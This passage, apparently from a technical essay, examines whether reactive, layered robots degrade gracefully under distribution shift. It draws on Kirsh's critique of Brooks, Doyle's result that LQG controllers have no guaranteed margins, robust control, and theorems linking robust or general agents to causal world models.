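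Dependence between failures can considerably weaken the benefit of separate parts without cancelling it. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same case, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right on all one million cases, though few projects could pay for 27 versions. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system of this kind may be less reliable than theory predicts, and they restricted the result to one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. When some proponents of the technique attacked the study, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined only one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures.

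Their suggestion for software also suits layered robots. Hardware designers look for causes that could disable several duplicate parts together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. For a robot, this would mean listing the features that each layer relies on and giving the bottom layer at least one sensor that the others don't use. Proving that the remaining risk is tiny is harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. A wandering office robot doesn't need to be that reliable, and its builders could learn a lot by changing one feature of a room at a time and recording which layers stop working.

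### Kirsh's objection that projections are too narrow

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) questioned whether narrow projections are enough for most intelligent behaviour. The paper appeared directly after Brooks's in *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh accepted that a robot can do a surprising amount with perceptual cues that take little computation. To enter doors, for instance, it may only need to detect a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. He added that this works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody introduces a new kind of door.

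A distribution shift that violates any of those conditions would break the layer. The cue still works after any change to a door's colour, material or handle, which fits Brooks's argument. But in a building with round-topped doors, the robot would have no other knowledge of doors to fall back on, and it would probably treat each one as a piece of wall without reporting an error.

Kirsh's example of picking things up is more damaging. A layer that grasps Coke cans might look for a streak of red and a shiny circular surface. Those cues don't help it pick up a coffee cup, although the two tasks are nearly the same. Objects that differ in almost all their surface details can still be alike at a more abstract level, and a robot that represents them at that level can transfer its skill from one to the other. (Some recent learned models similarly predict meaningful features instead of pixels.) In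 terms of the toy model, Kirsh's point undermines the assumption that all ten properties are equally likely to change. Surface details are easy to detect, but they vary a lot from place to place. A layer that relies on two of them could easily fail more often than a model that relies on six stable facts about shape and weight.

He also argued that some tasks can't be done from present perception alone, such as dealing with other agents whose actions one must predict, preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, and taking advice. Even making tea for guests requires working out the number of cups before pouring. This objection mainly concerns which tasks a layered robot can do, but it also affects robustness. Layered robots can usually recover from mistakes because they work where a bad move is easy to undo. Where a mistake can't be undone, reacting well to the next sensor reading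 may be too late.

Kirsh's last example was recovery from failure. When the standard adjustments don't fix a radio, a repairer works out what could be causing the fault. A layered robot has only a few fixed responses, such as switching to a simpler behaviour, but the same outward failure may need different remedies on different occasions. Kirsh granted that giving up can be better than forcing a solution. Allen's search for a new corridor whenever it sits idle is one of these fixed responses.

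Brooks answered the objection about the range of tasks in *Intelligence Without Reason* by arguing that most everyday activity is routine action in a fairly benign but always changing world, rather than problem-solving. He had also limited his original claim to the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, which leaves room for representations in language or deliberate reasoning. He was less willing to accept the compromise of putting a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers. He compared its benefit to the horizon effect in chess programs, which search a fixed number of moves ahead and so only push a problem beyond the point where they stop looking. In his view, the reactive layers improved performance a little but left the limits of the reasoning system in place.

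These replies address how much of life needs planning, but they don't explain how the can-grasping layer would manage a cup. According to Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Brooks essentially answered in his paper that time would tell how complex behaviour could become without central representations. Kirsh's examples don't undermine the claim of graceful degradation for changes that don't affect a layer's cues. But they give good reason to expect some layers to fail quite early, because the cues that are easiest to detect aren't necessarily the ones that stay the same.

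### Whether the layers contain representations

Other critics doubted that Brooks had done without representations. Kirsh noted that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with things in the world, such as edges or obstacles. If a message represents whatever it varies with, those wires carry representations. Brooks himself had written in 1990 that each of Allen's sonar returns "represented a repulsive force".

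Brooks replied that the numbers passed between his modules are too unlike standard representations to be called representations. They contain no variables for a reasoning process to fill in, and the robot does not use them to choose among rules. Brooks also accepted partial models of the world, and he reported in another abstract that robots of this type had used representations, expectations, plans and goals without central or symbolic representations. One example is Toto, a robot that built a map of its surroundings as it wandered and tracked its position on the map. Although readers who remember only the title of his paper could easily miss it, Brooks by then objected to central representation.

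Müller thinks both sides have misidentified the difference between Brooks's robots and traditional ones. A number in a traditional robot's memory may stand for a position in the room, but only to the programmer who chose that reading. The machine just passes the number through its circuits, as Allen does with its sonar distances. Müller concludes that Brooks's robots have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI" and that they differ in lacking central control. He was writing long after the original exchange, so Brooks's earlier statements are the nearest thing to a reply. They largely agree with Müller, since Brooks too emphasised that his robots had no central place of control. The two would still disagree about motivation, because Müller finds it odd to reject representations that, on his account, the older systems never had.

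The projection argument depends on how many decisions use the same piece of information, more than on whether that information is called a representation. Allen's bottom layer divides by the square of a sonar distance, and it goes wrong when that distance is wrong, whatever the number is called. Müller's emphasis on central control doesn't quite capture this either, because a single source of error can affect many decisions even in a robot with no central controller. Allen's layers all get their readings from a single Sonar module, although no module directs all the others.

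## Control theory: how an internal estimator can reduce tolerance to error

If a controller computes every command from one internal estimate, an error in the model behind that estimate affects every command. Control theory, the engineering of keeping machines such as aircraft and motors on target, has exact results about such controllers. These results concern single controllers without layers, so they bear on Brooks's objection to central models but not on his case for separate layers.

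### Feedback and its margins

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and sends a correction based on the measurement. Its designer has to assume how strongly the system responds to a command. If a motor is twice as strong as the designer assumed, every correction is twice as large as intended, and the machine may overshoot further each time until it swings out of control. If the motor is too weak, the corrections may not hold up a machine that would fall over without them. The gain margin is the range of multipliers on the assumed response within which control stays stable. For example, a margin from 0.8 to 1.5 covers anything from a motor 20% too weak to one 50% too strong.

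Delay can also turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction. Engineers express the delay in degrees, with 360 degrees for a full cycle, so at one cycle per second, 60 degrees is a sixth of a second. The phase margin is the smallest extra delay that makes the loop unstable, measured at the frequency at which a signal returns from a trip round the loop at its original strength. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, give 30 degrees as the usual minimum phase margin.

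The multiplier is a convenient measure of distribution shift because it doesn't depend on performance. A heavy load or a drained battery changes it. For the simple linear systems discussed here, control fails abruptly at the edge of the margin. Performance may worsen as the multiplier approaches that edge, but deviations still die out inside the margin and grow without limit outside it.

### A controller that measures everything

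The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard design for systems whose rates of change are weighted sums of their current state and the command. The designer chooses an objective function that adds up squared deviations and squared effort, then calculates the fixed weights that minimise it. While running, the controller multiplies each current measurement by its weight and adds the results. It is a reactive controller because it needs a model only during design.

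LQR stays stable when its command is multiplied by any constant above 1/2, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. These guarantees require positive weights in the cost and no terms that mix state and command (MIT, *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, 2026). They are generally weaker for controllers that work in discrete time steps (*Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, 2023).

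The reason for the guarantee is geometric. Suppose a wave of frequency ω goes once round the loop. Engineers write what comes back as a complex number L(jω), whose length gives the change in strength and whose angle gives the shift in timing. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the wave keeps itself going and the loop is on the edge of instability. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the condition that every LQR design satisfies:

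|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 for all ω

L therefore never enters a circle of radius 1 around the point −1. A response m times as strong turns L into mL, which equals −1 only where L = −1/m. For every m above 1/2, that point lies inside the circle. The 60 degrees follow similarly, because any number of length 1 outside the circle is at least 60 degrees from −1.

### A controller that infers what it can't measure

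LQR needs a sensor for every state variable, which few machines have. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller needs fewer sensors because it estimates the unmeasured variables with a Kalman filter. The filter runs a model alongside the real system, gives it the same commands, and predicts the next reading. It then corrects its estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The check proposed earlier for Allen's sonar made a similar comparison, but only to decide when to stop. LQG applies the LQR weights to the estimate as if it were a measurement. If the model is exact and the noise has the assumed statistics, no other controller has a lower average cost.

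LQR and the Kalman filter are each robust alone. *Robust stabilization loop design for gimbaled electro-optical imaging system* (2016) reports that a Kalman filter tolerates the same range of gain and phase errors as LQR. But the control theorist John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG, which combines the two, has no guaranteed margins ("There are none" is the entire abstract of his paper, as quoted by MacMillan and McCuller).

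Doyle's proof was a system with two state variables and one sensor. In matrix form it is A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1], C = [1 0], which written out means

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here a dot marks a rate of change, u is the command, y is the only reading, w is a disturbance that hits both states, and v is sensor noise. The multiplier m is 1 by design. Without control, x₂ grows by a factor of about 2.7 per second. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q demands tight control, and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal weights depend on two numbers:

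f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator
d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the estimator

LQR measures both states and sends u = −f(x₁ + x₂). It is stable for every m above 2/f, and since f is always more than 4, that limit is always below 1/2. LQG sends the same command but with estimates in place of x₁ and x₂. Two of the conditions for its stability are

1 + (1 − m)df > 0
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The upper condition requires m to stay below 1 + 1/(df), which is 1.056 when q and σ are both 1, 1.01 when both are 60, and 1.0001 when both are 9,600. In the last case, a motor 0.01% stronger than expected would make the system unstable. The lower limit on m also approaches 1. Doyle pointed out that engineers often made the design more aggressive, or assumed larger disturbances, in the hope of making it less sensitive. In this example, both changes make it more sensitive.

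### Why the estimator makes the loop fragile

The estimator's model contains u, while the real system receives m·u. Let e₁ and e₂ be the true states minus their estimates. Leaving out the noise, subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

ė₁ = (1 − d)e₁ + e₂
ė₂ = −d·e₁ + e₂ + (m − 1)u

When m is exactly 1, the last term vanishes and the errors die out whatever the controller commands. With any other m, each command adds to the estimation error and the error changes the next command, which creates a second feedback loop that the designer did not plan.

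With q = σ = 1, no noise, and a multiplier at the limit of 1.056, the system can rest indefinitely at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, away from its target of zero. The estimator settles at 0.947 and −1.171, so the estimated sum of the states is −0.224, although the true sum is zero. The regulator turns this estimate into a command of 0.947. The motor delivers 1.056 times as much, or 1.0, which is exactly the push needed to hold x₂ at −1. An estimation error of only 0.053 in x₁ is enough to cause this, because d and f together multiply it by about 18. Under LQR the system can't rest at this point, because a measured sum of zero produces no command and x₂ drifts away.

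The reading also stays 0.053 above the prediction the whole time. A monitor that checked for persistent differences could detect the fault, but LQG does not include one, so the failure is silent in the sense used for Allen. This failure differs from the error that gradually accumulates in policies that predict many video frames ahead, because the Kalman filter corrects its estimate against every reading and still goes wrong.

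### The same system under other controllers

The recalculated margins for Doyle's system depend strongly on the choice of controller. All the LQR and LQG designs below use q = 1. The retuned versions assume that the disturbance enters only x₂, at the same point as the command.

| Controller | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier | Phase margin | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | No limit | 62° | 0.27 s |
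| Doyle's LQG, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| Retuned LQG, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| Retuned LQG, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 s |
| Retuned LQG, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° | 0.27 s |
| PID | 0.33 | No limit | 46° | 0.08 s |

The comparison in this table unfairly favours LQR, which has two sensors. If the sensor for x₂ fails and reads zero, LQR's system becomes unstable at once, whatever the multiplier, whereas LQG does not use that sensor. No controller that only multiplies the current reading of x₁ by a fixed number can stabilise this system. The controller also needs information about how x₁ is changing, which an estimator can provide.

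A PID controller also runs without an estimator, and it is a fairer comparison than LQR because it uses the same single sensor as LQG. It reacts to the error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. The sum is a form of memory, like Allen's tally of wheel movements, but not a model. The tuning rule behind the figures was based on the false assumption that the system's states do not grow by themselves, yet the controller still coped with any response from a third of the design value upwards. LQR and PID are both tuned using a model of some kind, but neither uses one while running, so a mismatch between the model and the motor cannot feed an estimation error back into the commands.

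PID has weaknesses that the multiplier doesn't show. It tolerates less delay than any other controller in the table, even Doyle's LQG, because it reacts so quickly that 46 degrees of its oscillation pass in 0.08 seconds. It is also so sensitive to noise that, with these settings, a sudden jump of 0.01 in the reading changes the command by about 10. LQR can also be sensitive to delay. With q raised to a million, it keeps a phase margin of 70 degrees but tolerates less than 0.002 seconds of delay.

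The retuned designs show that a controller with an estimator can have wide margins even here. An estimator designed for large disturbances at the motor treats the extra push of a strong motor as one of them and corrects quickly from the readings. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) gives a general adjustment procedure that approaches the robustness of a controller with every state measured. But σ = 10¹² assumes an unrealistically large disturbance. It raises one of the estimator's correction factors from about 4 to about a million, so the estimate follows the sensor noise much more closely. The recovery also depends on where the assumed disturbance enters. If it hits both states, as in Doyle's version, no choice of q and σ allows a multiplier above 1.0625. Ursu and Toader report that controllers recovered by this method can also lose their robustness.

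### Whether the estimator is always the cause

A controller can be fragile even if nobody wrote a model into it. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) took a version of Doyle's problem with 0.1-second time steps and had a program search for a good controller by trial and improvement. The controller had two memory variables and four adjustable numbers, and the search used only the resulting cost, which the researchers computed exactly to save time. The best controller found had a cost 8.3% higher than that of the optimal LQG design. It tolerated multipliers from 0.963 to 1.011, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for LQG.

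The learned controller's memory may well act as an estimator, since the search was converging toward the LQG solution. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out estimators as a cause of low tolerance to error. It also shows that designing a controller without a model doesn't prevent low tolerance if training rewards performance at only one value of the multiplier. In a second test, on a simplified flexible aircraft, the learned controllers were too small to reproduce the LQG solution, yet some still had margins of little more than 1%.

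In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on the extra cost of any method that learns a linear controller from a fixed set of recorded data, including methods that feed the controller a stack of past readings. In their variant of Doyle's example, one parameter sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort. When that parameter is a hundred times smaller, a learner needs about a thousand times as much data for the same extra cost. They also note that certain systems lack robustness under any controller, so replacing the estimator would not help there.

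An estimator can also leave the margins unchanged. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds an estimator of outside disturbances to an aircraft's LQR controller and finds that the margins at the control inputs remain those of LQR. The only new limit it reports is on the yaw-rate sensor, whose signal could still grow about fortyfold before reaching it. In this design, the LQR controller still uses its own measurements, and the estimate supplements them, whereas in Doyle's example every command depends on the estimate.

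### How often it happens

A counterexample proves that fragility is possible but doesn't show that it is common. In a course example from UC Berkeley (2016), adding an estimator cut the phase margin from 65.5 to 32.8 degrees and introduced an upper limit of three times the design response. The resulting controller tolerates less error but could still be acceptable in practice.

Worse cases also occur outside proofs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) designs an LQG controller that balances a pole on a cart and measures only the cart's position. A 0.8% drop in the response makes the system unstable, almost regardless of the weights in the cost function. This system is difficult for any controller because the cart has to move left first to go right without dropping the pole. The same lecture tells students to look for a lack of robustness but adds that "it is not always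 an issue".

MacMillan and McCuller computed LQG controllers for mirror alignment at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, using noise measured at the site. All of the controllers had phase margins below 10 degrees. Engineers had encountered similar problems before Doyle's paper. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified study from the 1970s in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They attribute this to inadequate attention to stability margins. These cases are not a representative sample of controllers, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is.

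### Designing for a wrong model

Doyle's result helped start the field of robust control, which *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO* (2025) traces to the effort to restore the lost margins. Robust control designers keep the model but specify how wrong it may be, for example by allowing a multiplier anywhere between 0.7 and 1.4, and look for a controller that is stable over the whole range. One common method, H-infinity control, limits the largest amplification at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average over all frequencies.

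In the LIGO study, the pure LQG controllers amplified some frequencies up to about 70 times as much as a constant signal, and such a high peak goes with a small phase margin. MacMillan and McCuller therefore minimised the noise subject to a ceiling on the peak. This sacrifices some performance, because LQG already has the least noise that the model allows and adding a ceiling cannot lower it.

Venkataraman and Seiler found the same trade-off in learned controllers. They multiplied the command by a random factor during training, in ranges of up to 40% either way. Wider ranges produced wider margins but worse performance. By contrast, adding more random disturbance during training made the margins in Doyle's example smaller. This exposes the controller to stronger outside forces, but the motor still responds to commands in the same way throughout training.

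Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the designer knows the system. LQG was used in the space program and in aircraft design, where good models are often available, as Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design*. The designer of a robot for unfamiliar surroundings has less information and must choose the range of errors to design for before knowing which ones the robot will meet.

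## Theorems that tie adaptation to having a world model

Doyle's example shows that relying on an internal model can make a controller fragile, but other theorists have tried to prove that a controller can't do its job well without one. If they are right, a reactive controller that copes well with unfamiliar conditions must contain a world model, even if its designers didn't build one in.

### Two older theorems

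Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator chooses an action in response to the state of a system. Conant and Ashby called it good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the result, the simplest optimal regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, so each state gets one fixed action, and several states may share the same one. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly.

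This is a very weak sense of "model". Allen's Collide module sends a halt signal for some arrangements of obstacles and not for others, so with perfect sonar it could count as a model of the room. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, object that the mapping from states to actions could even be trivial. A regulator that takes the same action in every state qualifies, as long as this always leads to the same outcome. The outcome doesn't have to be good, since a robot that always crashes is perfectly predictable.

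Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) is more demanding but narrower. It applies to linear systems that must cancel a lasting disturbance, or follow a moving target, with no remaining error, even when the system's parameters change slightly. Francis and Wonham proved that the controller must feed back the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or target.

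The running sum in a PID controller is the simplest case. On a slope, gravity pulls a wheeled robot backwards with a constant force. A controller that reacts only to the current error can produce a counterforce only while some error remains, whereas the running sum grows until the error is zero and then keeps its value. In Francis and Wonham's sense, this memory is also a model of a constant force. A force that oscillates at a known frequency would require an oscillator of the same frequency in the controller. The principle therefore requires a model of the disturbance but not of the room, and a robot that can tolerate a few centimetres of error may not need even that.

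### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt's own theorem is about distribution shift, so it is more relevant to Brooks's claim. Their environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A causal model of it specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a score called the utility. A shift is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one at a value or moving it by a set amount. A shift can also be a random mixture of interventions, each happening with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it.

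An agent's regret under a shift is the best possible policy's average score minus the agent's own. Richens and Everitt proved that if this regret is at most δ under every such mixture, an observer can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score. It is exact when δ is zero. When δ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the scores but not their average.

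An invented example illustrates the proof. A delivery robot chooses its tyres before it goes out, without seeing the floor. Grooved tyres score 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one, and smooth tyres do the reverse. If it rains, the floor gets wet with probability 0.8, and an experimenter wants to recover this number from the robot's choices. She tells the robot that it will rain with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will dry the floor. The floor is then wet with probability 0.8q, so the best choice changes from smooth to grooved tyres when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. The experimenter raises q step by step, notes where the robot switches, and divides 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8.

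She can find the probability of a wet floor without rain in a similar way. If that probability is 0.1, then rain must influence the floor, because forcing it to rain changes how often the floor is wet. If the influence ran only from the floor to the rain, the probabilities with and without rain would be equal. The robot's choices therefore reveal the direction of cause and effect as well as the probabilities. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the intuition is to work backwards from the score to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

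The experimenter's estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch at any q from about 0.56 to 0.69, and the estimate could be anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. If its regret can be no higher than 0.01, the estimate falls between 0.79 and 0.81.

Richens and Everitt restricted the proof to decisions that don't affect the environment. Choosing tyres is such a decision, since it changes neither the weather nor the floor, but driving is not, because each movement changes what the robot senses next. They expected the result to extend to tasks like driving, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version that covers them. Their example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant and handles tools.

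The theorem is stronger for assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred, even though this may seem unrealistic. Adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

The theorem also applies to robots with explicit world models, because low regret under shifts requires a causal model and an accurate predictor isn't necessarily one. Even unlimited records of rain and wet floors can't show which causes the other without further assumptions or experiments. A predictor trained only on such records could forecast perfectly in familiar conditions and still fail when somebody dries the floor.

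Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy under any known shift of this type. But an agent with such a model won't necessarily learn fastest after an unknown shift. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) compared two models of a pair of variables with 20 possible values each, one with the correct causal direction and one with it reversed. When the shift changed the cause, the correct model had to revise 20 numbers and the reversed one 420, and the correct model adapted faster. When the shift changed the effect, the reversed model was faster in one of the two types of simulated data, and neither had a clear advantage in the other.

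### Pursuing many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents Brooks as the main opponent of the idea that intelligent behaviour requires a world model. It attributes to him the view that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations, and says that learned policies, including some VLAs, have largely supported that view. Brooks's position was more moderate, and the success of VLAs is relevant only to whether an agent can do without an explicit world model, not to independent layers.

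The environment in this theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the environment's rules never change. The agent's goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate.

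Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 states that an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, at depth 11. At depth 101 it is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Other failure rates give these limits for the same P:

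| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves 10% of the best success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must encode about as accurate a world model as an agent that achieves 90% of the best rate on goals with 101 sub-goals. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are long.

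The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot pushes a self-closing door that opens with probability 0.7. An experimenter offers it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which result it treats as more likely. At k = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so turning right is best. At k = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so turning left is best. The switch comes at k = 7, and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7 for the door's probability. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, but one with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

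Relative to an event's probability, the limit is much looser for rare events. For P = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error can reach 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent may therefore know almost nothing about events that rarely happen in its usual surroundings. If a shift makes one of these events common, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to be prepared for it.

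Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and questioned them about goals of increasing depth. At a depth setting of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with explicit models learned from the random steps, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

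### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 2 concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they can achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy places no limits on any individual transition probability. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and another with 0.2, the agent picks the first, but it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01. Its policy ranks actions, which isn't enough to predict what happens next.

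This fits the lower part of Brooks's design quite well, because Collide doesn't need to estimate where the robot will be ten moves later. Allen's top layer pursues a goal over many movements, but the only kind of goal it can be given is reaching a distant place. Theorem 1 applies to agents that succeed at many different goals that take many steps, so neither theorem implies that Allen contains a model of the laboratory.

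*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't observe the full state, as long as δ is below 0.5. The guaranteed accuracy is lower. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

He also proved that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is not random. With the self-closing door, an experimenter could ask an optimal robot to choose between several openings in a row and a single failure. It would prefer three openings (probability 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but one failure to four openings (0.24). From these two answers alone, the experimenter could infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

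Cifuentes admits that his result is counterintuitive, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. He notes that an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred only to observations, and that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

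A goal stated in terms of a robot's observations is easier to meet than one about the world, but it may be less useful. If Allen's goal were to keep every sonar reading above one metre, it could meet that goal while driving into a polished wall. Its owner wants it to avoid the wall itself, and that kind of goal requires knowledge of the world.

### Implicit and explicit models

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They did not prove that the agent uses this information to plan, as they acknowledge. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the conditions of Theorem 1, although no part of it predicts anything. The table's world model is implicit, whereas an explicit model is a separate part that produces predictions. Extracting an implicit model can take a lot of work, because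 even their small test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities and each needs its own series of questions.

Networks can learn something closer to an explicit representation without being designed to. Richens and Everitt describe a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions outside the training distribution.

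Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its senses. The observer imposes this model, and it may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The recovery theorems avoid this problem because the recovered probabilities have to match those of the real environment.

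Implicit models hardly conflict with Brooks's objection to central models, because the theorems don't specify whether the information is spread over many layers of the agent or concentrated in one place.

An implicit model also gives a robot no prediction to compare with its next sensor reading, so failures can go undetected. A VLA that followed long, varied instructions almost perfectly might contain much of the same information about the world as a WAM, but it would still need an extra mechanism to detect that its surroundings had changed.

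### Near-optimal adaptation and gradual decline

The 2025 theorem has little bearing on distribution shift because it concerns new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. If a floor becomes slippery, the model in the agent's policy still describes the old floor. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In the familiar environment, an agent can sometimes plan knowing only how often rain and wet floors occur together. After somebody dries the floor, the agent also needs to know which causes the other.

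The 2024 theorem requires nearly optimal performance under every shift, which is much more than Brooks asked for. Suppose the delivery robot can also choose all-weather tyres, which score 0.8 on any floor. If it always chooses them, it scores 0.8 under every shift. The best possible policy scores between 0.8 and 1, so the robot's regret never exceeds 0.2. Its performance doesn't degrade, yet we can't infer anything about rain or floors from its choices. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is informative only when δ is small. Always choosing the all-weather tyres involves the same kind of trade-off as robust control.

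Brooks would prefer to add a moisture sensor. A robot that measures the floor just before choosing its tyres can choose correctly every time without knowing anything about rain. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks like this, where one fixed rule is best under every shift, because adapting to the shifts is then trivial. But they count the loss of an input as a shift. If the moisture sensor fails, the best choice again depends on the chance of rain and its effect on the floor, and a robot that doesn't know these can only guess or fall back on all-weather tyres. Reacting to a direct measurement can therefore replace a causal model as long as the measurement is reliable, and Allen's measurements of the polished wall are not.

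A controller can also meet Brooks's requirement while performing far below the optimum. If a better policy could still reach 0.90 at the largest shift in the first section's table, the sloping controller's regret there would be 0.60, too high for us to infer much about the world from its choices. If no policy could do better than the cliff controller at shifts up to size 3, its regret over that range would be zero. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a limited set of shifts still has some causal knowledge. But a controller can have low regret up to size 3 and still collapse at size 4.

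## Experiments with behaviour-based robots, 1986 to the 2000s

Brooks's claim was about physical robots, and he and others built many of them from the mid-1980s onwards. Roboticists called them behaviour-based because each part of the controller produces a behaviour, such as following a wall. Much of what the builders published is description. In the mid-1990s, Matthies, Gat and colleagues complained in *Mars Microrover Navigation* that most reports on robotic vehicles gave speeds, distances and completed missions on a few courses, but not how reliability varied with the terrain, which is needed to draw a degradation curve.

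### Robots from Brooks's laboratory

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks describes four robots that worked in offices and laboratories: Allen, Tom, Jerry and Herbert. He doesn't say how many times each robot ran or failed. His descriptions show that the robots could do certain things, but not how often they succeeded or how much a room could change before they failed.

Tom and Jerry, the two toy cars, mainly demonstrated how little computing a layered controller needs. Each of their infrared sensors produced a single bit indicating whether something was near, and the three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Herbert, a more ambitious robot, had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors and an arm, and it collected empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of the controller that parked Herbert in front of a can did not signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm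 started searching when the wheels stopped. Brooks saw this as an advantage, since a robot whose controller does not depend on a particular next step can respond easily when circumstances change. However, a robot may also stop for reasons unrelated to cans, and wheel motion alone does not distinguish these cases. Gat's 1998 history treats Herbert as the high point of subsumption, after which the approach seemed to reach a plateau.

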